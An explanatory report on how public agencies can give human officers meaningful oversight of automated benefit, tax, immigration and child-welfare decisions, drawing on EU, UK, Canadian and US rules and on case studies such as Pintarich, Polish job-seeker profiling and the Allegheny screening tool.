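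Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use the system. A public body must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

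Neither article generally requires a person to look at every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watch list, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agency could comply with both articles and still send automated refusals of benefits, if the GDPR allowed it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use before its date comes under the rules only if its design then changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That date appears in the regulation's paragraph on systems already in use, so a body that introduces a new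 benefits-scoring system in 2028 should expect to comply from the start. Cooley (2026), a law firm's overview, lists 2030 as the new deadline for public authorities' systems generally.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Providers that follow the official standards can presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. Public bodies preparing for 2027 therefore have no official standard yet for effective oversight.

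### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This definition combines two of the approaches that Green found, since it uses meaningful involvement to define "solely". Organisations may generally make such decisions if they provide safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law is stricter about sensitive data, such as the health records behind a claim for disability benefit. Without the claimant's explicit consent, an agency would usually need both legal authority and a substantial public interest.

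The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, set out what meaningful involvement requires in draft guidance. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
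- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects meaningful human involvement in every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. People who only design the system or enter the data do not count either. On this view, the Dutch staff who typed in student-grant forms after 1986 would not have been meaningfully involved in the decisions that followed. Organisations should also record how the reviewer took part.

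The draft is less clear about fixed rules. It says a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information, not if it simply applies a rule that a person has already set. The ICO's example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. A broad reading of this could exclude a refusal based on comparing 1,800 with 1,500, although the draft also lists the refusal of a benefit as a decision with legal effect. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, applying the EU's version of the law, treats any fully automated act with legal effects as a decision, such as a tax assessment. The difference matters because some of the most damaging systems, including Robodebt, applied fixed rules.

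### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, comes closest to the four questions. Departments complete a questionnaire that places each system on one of four impact levels. The level depends partly on how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed. Effects are brief and reversible at level one and permanent at level four. In the 2021 wording that Green quotes, people had to be able to intervene at specific points in decisions at the two higher levels, and a person had to make the final decision. At the two lower levels, the system could decide alone. The government has since revised the directive but kept this graduated approach.

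American federal agencies work under M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classes AI as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. For high-impact AI, agencies must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight and a route of appeal. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot escape these duties merely by adding an officer. It can still argue that the output was not a principal basis for the officer's decision.

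### Where the texts mix review with monitoring

All five sets of rules address individual cases and the system as a whole, but they often use the same words for both.

| | Review of individual cases | Monitoring of the system | Where the two blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A person can obtain human intervention after an automated decision | Recital 71, part of the preamble, calls for sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors | "Intervention" could mean repeating the calculation or reconsidering the claim |
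| AI Act | Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output | Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, and deployers must monitor operation and keep logs | Article 14 puts both jobs under "human oversight" |
| UK rules | Somebody must assess each decision before it applies | Spot checks can show how the system performs, but do not count as involvement | Reviewers must understand risks that they can learn about only from monitoring |
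| Canadian directive | A person makes the final decision at the higher impact levels | Departments must monitor outcomes for unintended results | An "intervention point" could be a check on the case or on the system |
| US memorandum | People need access to human review and appeal | Agencies must test before use and monitor afterwards | One requirement covers oversight, intervention and accountability together |

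The overlap in the AI Act is likely to cause the most trouble. An agency could appoint two well-trained analysts, give them a dashboard and a stop button, and reasonably believe it had arranged human oversight. Yet the analysts might do everything Article 26 requires without opening a single claimant's file. An agency could also make the opposite mistake, naming all 250 officers as overseers and expecting them to detect anomalies visible only to someone with figures for the whole caseload. To avoid both mistakes, it can record separately who judges cases and who watches the system, and cite the legal duty each person is meeting.

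### The token reviewer

A rule that applies only to solely automated decisions tempts agencies to add a person who does very little and then claim the decisions are exempt. Under the GDPR, Duarte's agency would need legislation to send automated refusals, which could take years. It would also have to give claimants the explanation described in the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. If an officer is meaningfully involved in each refusal, Article 22 and the right to that explanation do not apply, though administrative law may still entitle the claimant to reasons.

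If officers spent ten seconds approving each of the 50,000 monthly claims, the work would take about 139 hours, less than one full-time post. Ten minutes on each file would take more than 8,300 hours, or about 52 posts at 160 hours a month. Green observes that if these laws are read literally, any nominal human involvement defeats the protection.

European regulators rejected that reading in their joint guidelines of 2018, which said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than a token gesture. The SCHUFA ruling added a test of how strongly the final decision depends on the score in practice.

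The Dutch authority then tried to describe real involvement in a consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The draft advises that assessors should be able to consider relevant information that the algorithm did not use. If they cannot, the decision may still count as solely automated. In one example, an algorithm treats a very high amount as a sign of fraud, when a person would immediately see that somebody had misplaced a comma. In another, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected. The draft also recognises that people have biases of their own, and that asking for more information can burden the person concerned.

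The Dutch draft goes further than the ICO's criteria in one respect. The ICO asks the reviewer to take account of the data and factors on which the decision was based. An officer who carefully rechecked the two wages against the limit might satisfy that, but under the Dutch draft the officer should also be free to consider Duarte's note about her payday. The Dutch approach seems better for benefit refusals, because the mistake is often in the system's own data.

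The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published its final guidance in July 2025, organised around people, technology and design, process, and governance. The accompanying press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), warns against intervention that is only symbolic and mentions time pressure and unclear systems as obstacles. The guidance offers questions and examples but sets no minimum standard, so an agency still has to show from its own records that its officers really influenced decisions.

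Regulators can also weaken the incentive by attaching duties to the system's use, whether or not a person takes part. The American memorandum and the AI Act both do this. For most Annex III systems, the Act will give people a right to an explanation when a decision with significant effects relies on the system's output, even if an officer made the decision. The new British rules instead allow most automated decisions with safeguards, so an agency has less to gain from pretending that a person decided, but it may also automate more decisions openly.

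Even a regulator with a clear test needs evidence from the agency, as the Dutch tax administration's case shows. In August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) asked the administration to check all its automated selection tools, which numbered more than 100. For over half of them, the selection criteria were based on general experience or had no documented basis. Some tools had no human intervention, or the administration did not know whether they had any. A lack of human intervention is not always unlawful, because a selection without significant effects does not require it beforehand.

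The authority set separate conditions for monitoring a system and reviewing a decision. For monitoring, the administration must examine the risk of discrimination before it uses a tool and check for discrimination periodically afterwards. For review, it must ensure that a selection has no significant consequences for a taxpayer until a person has meaningfully intervened, and that the selection does not automatically have other significant effects. The finance ministry's internal note on the letter, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025), recorded the authority's finding that the available information did not show whether the administration complied with Article 22. The administration committed to producing a plan by 1 December 2025.

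## Giving the officer authority to depart from the output

An officer who concludes that Duarte should have her allowance must also be able to grant it. This requires the legal power to decide the claim, the agency's permission to decide against the system's recommendation, and the practical means to do so, such as a working button. An agency can easily provide one of these and assume it has provided all three.

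### Legal power, permission and practical means

| | What the officer needs | Where it comes from | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | The right to make this decision for the body or office-holder named in the statute | Statute, delegation, written authorisation | A court may treat the officer's decision as invalid |
| Permission | Managers and policies that accept departures from the output | Job description, targets, the way managers react | Officers could override but expect trouble if they do |
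| Practical means | A working override, the whole file, somebody to escalate to | Software design, access rights, staffing | Officers approve outputs they disagree with, because they have no other way to close the case |

Suppose Duarte's agency takes on temporary staff for the summer. Their screens have a button for changing the outcome, and their team leader encourages them to use it. If nobody has authorised them to decide claims, their corrections may be legally invalid. A permanent colleague has the authorisation and the button, but her manager asks her every Monday why she overrides more recommendations than average. Another has the authorisation and a sympathetic manager, but his screen offers only "approve" and "return to queue", and a returned claim comes back the next morning with the same recommendation.

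The EDPS briefing on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), lists several common false assumptions, including the belief that operators have authority to decide. Operators may accept an output they doubt because they fear the consequences of overriding it, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. The briefing's example is the algorithm that Ofqual, the exams regulator, used in 2020 to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

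### Delegation and fettering

An office-holder needs a legal basis to delegate a statutory power, because Parliament chose who should exercise the power and answer for it. No minister or commissioner could decide every case personally, so statutes commonly allow delegation. Australian tax law, for example, gives the Commissioner of Taxation the power to remit, or cancel, interest on late tax. The Commissioner delegated this power to the office of Deputy Commissioner, and authorised officers use it in the Deputy's name. In Britain, officials can generally act in a minister's name without a written delegation. All these arrangements rely on a person who can weigh the case, and it is doubtful whether they implicitly cover a computer program.

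The rule against fettering concerns how that person uses the power. An agency may adopt a policy for typical cases, but whoever decides must be willing to consider an exception. Suppose the housing statute lets the agency disregard income that gives a misleading picture of a claimant's means. The agency may tell officers to normally ask the employer to confirm an early wage, but it must not forbid them to look at Duarte's bank statements if her employer doesn't reply.

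An agency that makes officers accept whatever the system recommends may break both rules. The system then in effect exercises a power that nobody lawfully gave it, and its thresholds work as a policy without exceptions. Counsel, a magazine for barristers in England and Wales, similarly argues that weak human oversight of automated benefit decisions may amount to unlawful delegation or fettering. It describes these as challenges claimants could bring, so the law is not yet settled. If officers can override the system in practice, they can make exceptions, which resolves much of the fettering problem but cannot make up for a missing delegation.

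Parliament can authorise automated decisions by statute. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 permits the use of computers in making benefit decisions, or determinations that lead to them. As Counsel notes, the section presumes that a person is responsible for operating the computers. That responsibility sounds closer to technical monitoring than to review, so the section may allow an automated refusal even if no officer has read the file. It is less clear that the section would help an agency whose rules also require someone to weigh the claimant's circumstances. The Act also long predates language models, and benefits computers at the time mostly did arithmetic.

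### A tax letter that no officer had read

An officer can hold the power to decide while a program produces the text sent to the public. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a case in which that text did not reflect a decision the officer had made.

Joseph Pintarich had filed several tax returns late and owed the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) about 821,000 Australian dollars in tax and 335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the ATO to remit, or cancel, all the interest. The officer handling the request spoke to Pintarich by phone and noted that he should pay the tax in full while the ATO considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February, it would "all be over and done with". He asked for the terms in writing to take to his bank.

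The officer typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. In the resulting letter, the ATO agreed to accept a lump sum of 839,115.43 dollars, described as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out, and could not later explain how the sentence about interest had got there. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The ATO then told him it was still considering the interest, and in May 2015 it demanded about 345,000 dollars more, part of which it later remitted.

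Both sides accepted that if the ATO had already decided to remit the interest, it could not decide again. Two of the three judges held that it had made no such decision. They agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, meant his payment would settle everything. But to remit the interest, somebody at the ATO had to reach a conclusion through a "mental process" and then express it outwardly, and the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest.

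The third judge, Justice Kerr, dissented because the officer had authority to decide, had discussed the request with the taxpayer and had deliberately produced a letter. Kerr compared this to dictating a letter, getting it back with a mistake in it, and signing it without checking. In Kerr's view, an agency should not be able to disown an apparent decision by pointing to what its officer was privately thinking. Kerr also thought that the usual expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted this because of how much agencies now combine human and automated work. The High Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018), so the majority's ruling stands.

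The officer in this case had the legal power to remit any amount, but he believed that an internal policy limited officers of his grade to 75,000 dollars, so he prepared a recommendation for somebody more senior. He also could not customise the letter's text or its interest calculation, according to a statement in Accountants Daily, a trade publication.

Pintarich lost the benefit of a favourable letter under the mental-process test, but the test can also help the public. In the Revenue NSW matter, a lawyer applied much the same test to the agency's garnishee orders and concluded that they were unlawful. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, saw the Pintarich ruling as raising the question of how well traditional doctrines still fit a digital administration. The majority accepted that its account of a decision might not apply to every issue, and the tax power in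 the case had no provision for decisions by computer. Some Australian statutes do, such as the Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a program's decision can stand as the agency's own. An agency without such a provision is safest if an officer reads the final letter, can edit it, and has personally reached the conclusion in it.

### Job-seeker profiling in Poland

Advisers in Polish job centres had a formal right to override the computer's output but rarely used it. In 2014 the labour ministry introduced a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. The descriptions below are based on Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, and the shares come from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

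| Profile | Supposed employment potential | Share of unemployed people | Help they could apply for |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | 2% to 5% | A limited range, including money to start a business |
| II | Average | About two thirds | The widest range |
| III | Lowest | About 30% | Almost nothing in practice |

The score came from 24 questions. The software answered eight using data already on record, such as age, sex and length of unemployment. An adviser asked the others and matched each reply to a fixed list of answers, which the unemployed person could not see. The system then proposed a profile, which the adviser could accept or change, but the adviser had to type a justification for any change. Under the ministry's handbook, advisers could change the profile if they sensed that a person's attitude did not fit the answers given. The unemployed person had no right of appeal.

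According to early ministry figures, advisers had changed only 0.58% of all profiles. Ignorance of the option cannot explain much of this, because 49.3% of advisers had changed a profile at least once. The average adviser was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, which at that rate means one or two changes each. Later research put the share of changes below 4%.

The people who used the system did not think the profiles were right, so a low figure may not mean that they were. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, likewise found that advisers were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it.

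Part of the explanation is that disagreeing with the software took effort and was recorded. Advisers had to justify changing a profile but not accepting one, and the average profiling interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, which left little time to write a justification. A message highlighted in green reminded them that the software registered every change, and the ministry could inspect the record. AlgorithmWatch reports that advisers also feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

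Supervisors probably had their own reasons to discourage changes. The ministry had promoted the tool as an objective alternative to advisers' subjective assessments, and it wanted job centres to work more uniformly. An office that changed many profiles would have seemed to be going back to subjective, inconsistent assessment. The pressure varied between areas. In many, the computer's result was effectively final, while elsewhere staff treated the score as one part of a wider assessment. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected such circumstances. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an output without enough checking, is therefore only one possible reason for a low override rate.

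Polish law left more room for judgement than the software did. It required help suited to each person's needs and listed 15 factors without weighting them. The ministry turned these into fixed points. It also adjusted the formula so that about 60% of people would fall into profile II and 20% into each of the others, though the actual shares differed. In a common-law country, a job-seeker might have argued that this fettered the advisers' discretion. The advisers' freedom to depart from the score would have been a weak defence for the ministry, because only 0.58% of profiles were changed.

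The government withdrew the system in 2019 for other reasons. After a court case, the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, had obtained the questions and scoring rules and published them. The state audit office had found profiling ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination, since the rules treated women differently from men and made single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to end up in profile III. The human rights commissioner had also challenged the law in the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in statute which personal data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to the government.

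### Reasons for rejecting, none for accepting

The British Home Office uses a tool with a similar imbalance. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC, recommends people for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International, which published *Automating the hostile environment*, obtained documents about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. The training materials mention recommendations on EU Settlement Scheme cases, bail conditions and "returns", meaning deportations. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection.

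Privacy International argues that this design, combined with targets and backlogs, encourages officials to approve recommendations without thinking. The group bases this argument on the design alone and gives no figures for how often officials accept recommendations.

The Home Office describes IPIC as a way of organising work. In a statement quoted in an ICO decision notice of November 2024, the department said the tool applies rules to records and recommends what the next immigration action "to be considered could be". It said this lets staff spend their time on casework instead of searching for the next suitable record. The department refused to disclose exactly which decisions and actions the recommendations cover, saying migrants could use the information to game the system.

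The missing explanation matters a great deal if accepting a recommendation leads straight to stricter bail conditions. It matters less if acceptance only opens a file, because an official still has to decide what to do about the person. The Home Office has withheld the list of actions, so outsiders cannot tell how often each happens.

It makes more sense to ask for a reason whether the officer accepts or rejects a recommendation than to drop the explanation for rejections, which technical staff need to find recurring faults. Suppose Duarte's officer has 200 claims a month, and the system recommends refusing 40 of them, four wrongly. If only rejecting a recommendation requires a reason, and each reason takes three minutes to write, the officer saves 12 minutes a month by approving all four wrong refusals. If the officer has to write a sentence about every recommended refusal, approval no longer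 saves any writing. At a minute each, the sentences take 40 minutes a month. Each needs to mention something from the file, such as the dates of the two wages, because otherwise the officer could paste in "agree with recommendation" 40 times.

### Writing the authority down

Much of the content of an authority clause is available in EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. Under the checklist, the task description should explicitly mention the possibility of overriding the system, and the organisation should record and analyse all overrides. Operators should also have "stop-the-line" authority, a power to halt the entire system if they suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal. Duarte's agency could combine these points with the lessons from Poland and the Home Office in a clause like this:

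1. You decide the claims assigned to you. You may depart from the system's recommendation whenever the law or the facts of the case require it.
2. When the system recommends a refusal, give a reason that refers to the file, whether you accept or reject the recommendation. You have equally long to correct either choice.
3. Nobody may penalise you for an honest override, even if it proves wrong. A manager who disagrees may refer the claim to a senior officer, who decides it in their own name and gives reasons.
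4. If you suspect that the system is repeating an error, you may stop all similar refusals at once. The duty manager must decide within one working day whether to halt the whole system, and must record the reasons for restarting it.

The first point works only if the officer has a valid authorisation, since a job description cannot give the officer a power that a statute gives to someone else. The software must also let the officer use that power, so the agency should check before launch that an officer can change the outcome, edit the letter and open every document the system used.

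Protection from reprisal has to cover approvals and overrides equally. If managers question the officer after a mistaken override but blame the software after a mistaken approval, approving remains the safer choice for the officer. The EDPS recommends that organisations look for the underlying causes of a failure instead of a scapegoat, and that they have a documented way of settling disagreements, including when a person disagrees with a high-confidence output.

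The power to halt the system is harder to draft, because an unnecessary stop also hurts people. If one officer could freeze all 50,000 claims on a suspicion, families who plainly qualified would wait for their money. Under the fourth point, an officer who suspected a fault with irregular earnings could delay at most 2,000 claims, and grants would continue. The EDPS checklist goes further and lets operators stop everything themselves. That is sensible when a fault could affect every output, such as a failure in the feed of wage records, if enough staff can still process claims by hand. The one-day limit exists because an agency can otherwise take months to act on a warning, as Australia's employment department did before it paused the cancellation of income support payments.

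### Whether easy overrides bring back inconsistency

Making it easy for officers to override the output could bring back the unequal treatment that automation was meant to reduce. The Dutch grant officials who gave women less money were using their discretion, and research on American judges has found racial bias in some of their departures from risk scores. The EDPS briefing quotes a warning that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", partly because human bias undermines the algorithm's consistency.

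In Poland, however, advisers who were discouraged from overriding the output still used their discretion when entering the data, where it was much harder to see. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One adviser told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she recorded some homeless people as facing "too much competition" and others as lacking job-seeking skills, depending on what she thought the real difficulty was. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. Choices made while entering the answers did not count as changed profiles, so they did not appear in the official override figures.

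When an officer overrides the output openly and gives a written reason, the agency can check the decision. Suppose that over a year an officer overturns 20% of recommended refusals for claimants born in the country and 5% for claimants born abroad with similar files. A senior colleague can read the reasons and judge whether anything in the files explains the difference. The agency could not easily make that comparison if the officer had instead adjusted the facts at data entry.

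The agency can also insist that an officer may depart from the output but not from the law. Duarte's officer may find that the second wage belongs to August, if the statute allows that reading, but may not grant the allowance out of sympathy to someone whose income really is over the limit. Overrides that leave a person worse off call for more caution. The EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact. An agency that cannot do this for every claim could at least require it when an officer wants to refuse a claim that the system would have granted.

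Some inconsistency will remain. Where the rule requires no judgement and the system is very accurate, more overrides may mean more mistakes. Consistency is worth much less where the system gets the facts wrong. In the worked example, the system consistently gives 800 people with irregular earnings the wrong answer every month, and preventing officers from overriding it would not change that.

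## Giving the officer the understanding to judge the output

The officer reviewing Duarte's claim may have the legal power to grant it and a working button for doing so, and still approve the refusal because 1,800 is more than 1,500 and nothing on the screen looks odd. To notice the mistake, the officer has to know what to compare the output with. Agencies often try to provide this knowledge by explaining how the system works, but that explanation is mostly useful to the system's engineers.

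### What the officer needs to know

The officer first has to know the law and the facts of the case, which here means what the statute counts as income and what Duarte says about her payday. The officer also has to know which data the system used and which it missed. If it takes wages from the tax register by the date they were received and never reads the free-text box, her explanation had no effect on the recommendation.

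The officer also has to know what the output means. An error rate of 30% among claims with Duarte's risk score is a frequency in a group of claims that nobody has looked into yet. Once the officer has found that Duarte's payslips match her bank statements, the 30% no longer applies to her claim. An officer who refuses the allowance because the claim is "high risk" has treated the group's frequency as a finding about Duarte.

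Finally, the officer needs to know the conditions in which the system tends to fail, described so that they are recognisable in a file. "Check the dates if you see two wages from one employer in a month" is much easier to use than "Reduced accuracy for non-standard income patterns".

| | What the officer needs to know | What the technician needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Law | What the statute requires for this claimant | The specification, and who approved it |
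| Data | Which records the system used on this claim, how old they are and what it ignored | How every feed and field works across the caseload |
| Score | How many claims in 100 with this score had an error, and what counted as one | How the model calculates the score, and whether its probabilities are accurate |
| Failure | What a known fault looks like in a file | What causes the fault and how often it occurs |

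An officer can do this job without knowing what logistic regression is.

### An accurate explanation and a missing reason

Suppose the system sends Duarte's officer this explanation with its recommendation: "Income received 1 to 31 July: 1,800 euros. Limit: 1,500 euros. The result would change if income were at least 300 euros lower." The explanation is accurate, and an engineer could trace both wages to the tax register and confirm the sum. The officer refuses the claim and pastes the explanation into the letter.

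The letter now explains how the program reached its result, but it does not justify the refusal. Suppose, as before, that the statute lets the agency disregard income that gives a misleading picture of a claimant's means. To justify a refusal, the officer would have to decide whether the second wage does that, and say why Duarte's account of her payday makes no difference. The letter does neither. If the officer tried to write those missing sentences, they would probably come out like this:

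"Ms Duarte normally earns 900 euros a month. Her employer paid the August wage on 31 July because 1 August was a Saturday. Counting both wages in July would give a misleading picture of her means. I therefore disregard the second wage and grant the allowance."

The explanation is still useful because it directs the officer to the payment on 31 July. It might even satisfy the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, which concerned the procedure applied to a person's data, but an accurate explanation does not guarantee that the decision is justified.

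The gap is wider with a statistical model. An explanation might correctly list two recent changes of address among the factors that raised Duarte's risk score. Moving house is not a ground for refusing her an allowance, so an officer who cited it in the letter would be presenting a risk factor as a legal reason. An officer can also give sound reasons for a decision without knowing how the model weighted any factor, provided those reasons rest on the law and the file.

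### What Allegheny's screening tool predicts

The most detailed evidence on whether officers notice wrong scores comes from Allegheny County, whose child-protection hotline began using the Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Call workers decide whether to "screen in" a report for investigation or close it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied what the workers did when the tool showed them incorrect scores.

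The tool predicts two events that the county can count, although people often describe its score as the risk of abuse or neglect. One model estimates the probability that the authorities will place a child outside the home, and the other the probability that somebody will report the child again. Both were trained on reports the county received between April 2010 and July 2014, using records of earlier welfare contact, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health.

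The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. An 18 could therefore mean that one of four siblings is likely to be the subject of another call. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

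### When the tool showed wrong scores

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that faulty database queries were returning zeros for some of the information the models used. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close to it, but some were far too low or far too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. They excluded reports the county was legally required to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

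The workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but they changed which kinds of reports they chose. Among reports whose recalculated scores qualified for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They were also good at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the others. If they had just followed the displayed scores, the two shares would have been the same. The results of the investigations largely supported their decisions. More than half of the underestimated reports they investigated led the agency to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of the others in the same band.

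Workers corrected scores that were too high much less often. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Below the top scores, they showed no clear pattern of correcting overestimates. Some of this difference may come from caution, since missing a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit, and some from the rule that a supervisor had to approve closing a labelled report. The study could not separate these causes.

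It also measured the workers against the score the tool should have shown, which is itself only a prediction, so a worker who disagreed with both scores might have been right. Experience is not a dependable protection against wrong scores either. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found no evidence that more experienced workers compensated for them better.

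### Caseworkers discussing scores in Colorado

The Allegheny data show what workers decided but not what they were thinking. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of screening meetings covering 207 reports. The child-protection agency in Douglas County, Colorado, filmed the meetings for the study soon after it introduced a similar tool. Teams reviewed the family's history and the new report and made a provisional decision. Those randomly assigned to use the tool then opened the score.

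Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse, but saw a score of 16 and looked again at cuts that nobody could rule out as signs of abuse. In the other, the team saw a score of 20 and alerted colleagues already dealing with the family. Across the transcripts, the score had no significant statistical relationship with the decision.

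The caseworkers had a mandatory three-hour training session, but many did not understand what the tool showed them. Some admitted they had not read the materials or did not know which records the tool used. They assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but this tool did not use such records. For each score, the screen showed the share of children whom the authorities later placed outside the home, which was 35% at a score of 20 and below 5% for scores under 9. The caseworkers discussed only the score itself, a number from 1 to 20. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant.

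When a score differed from their own judgment, they usually looked for a fault in the tool. Some of their explanations were right. The tool did not use information from the current report, so a child with a fresh injury and no earlier contact with the agency could get a very low score. Other explanations were guesses, for example that alcohol had inflated the score. Eiermann and colleagues never saw them question a score that matched their judgment. Even independent officers may therefore check an output only when they disagree with it, and miss mistakes that both they and the system make.

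The study covers one county in the early months of a tool that has since changed, and the caseworkers knew researchers would study the recordings. The study doesn't establish whether they were right to ignore so many scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a later randomised study in Northampton County, in which supervisors who received scores alongside the case records did change their decisions, mainly for the children at highest predicted risk.

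### Why the workers could tell that a score was wrong

Allegheny's workers had heard the call and could open the county's records themselves, so they had two sources of information that did not depend on the faulty calculation. If a failed query made the tool miss an earlier welfare contact, a worker could still find that contact in the database. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access a key reason for the result, though their study could not test that by taking the access away.

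The call and the records help an officer catch different errors. By rereading the records, the officer can catch errors in the system's copy of them. Information the system never had, such as a caller's description of an injury, can show that a correctly calculated score is misleading. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment by Grimon and Mills in child protection, the score also came from past welfare records that workers could already open.

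In Duarte's case, checking the tax register would expose any wage that the system had copied wrongly, but it would also confirm that both July wages were real. Only her note, or a call to her employer, explains why there are two. An officer who sees just the score and a list of the data behind it has no independent information for checking or explaining the wages.

Allegheny's workers had also learned the job before the tool was introduced, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired afterwards would judge the output as well. An agency can reduce the risk that they won't by having new officers decide practice files on their own before they see their first recommendation.

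### How explanations affect people's judgement

An obvious way to help officers notice wrong outputs is to have the system explain its outputs. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested this in medicine. In the study, 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. They sometimes received a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model, and one in three of these recommendations was deliberately wrong. Each choice scored 1 if a panel of experts considered it best, 0.5 if fair and 0 if poor.

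| What the clinician saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Correct recommendation | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, with an explanation listing four features of the patient's history | 0.262 |

The short list of features looked like a sensible summary of the case, but clinicians who saw it beside a wrong recommendation did significantly worse than when they had no recommendation. The difference between 0.298 and 0.262 was too small to show that the explanation itself caused the decline. Still, no type of explanation protected the clinicians from wrong recommendations, and their confidence in their choices barely changed.

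Technical knowledge didn't help either. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who said they knew nothing about it. Yet clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to be slightly less accurate and more confident. This suggests that resistance to a system's advice is a poor measure of understanding, although these are correlations based on people's own ratings and cannot show that a course in machine learning would worsen anyone's judgment.

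Allegheny's tool showed workers a score with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that listing the data behind each score might have helped workers spot the false zeros, but might also have led them to trust the list and stop opening the original records.

An agency can try to get the benefit without the risk by showing facts that the officer can check, each with a link to its source. An officer can easily compare "Earlier reports: 0" with a family's record, but not "family history: low contribution". But staff in Douglas County overlooked placement rates shown in the middle of the screen, so officers need to practise using such information.

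### When the file arrives as a summary

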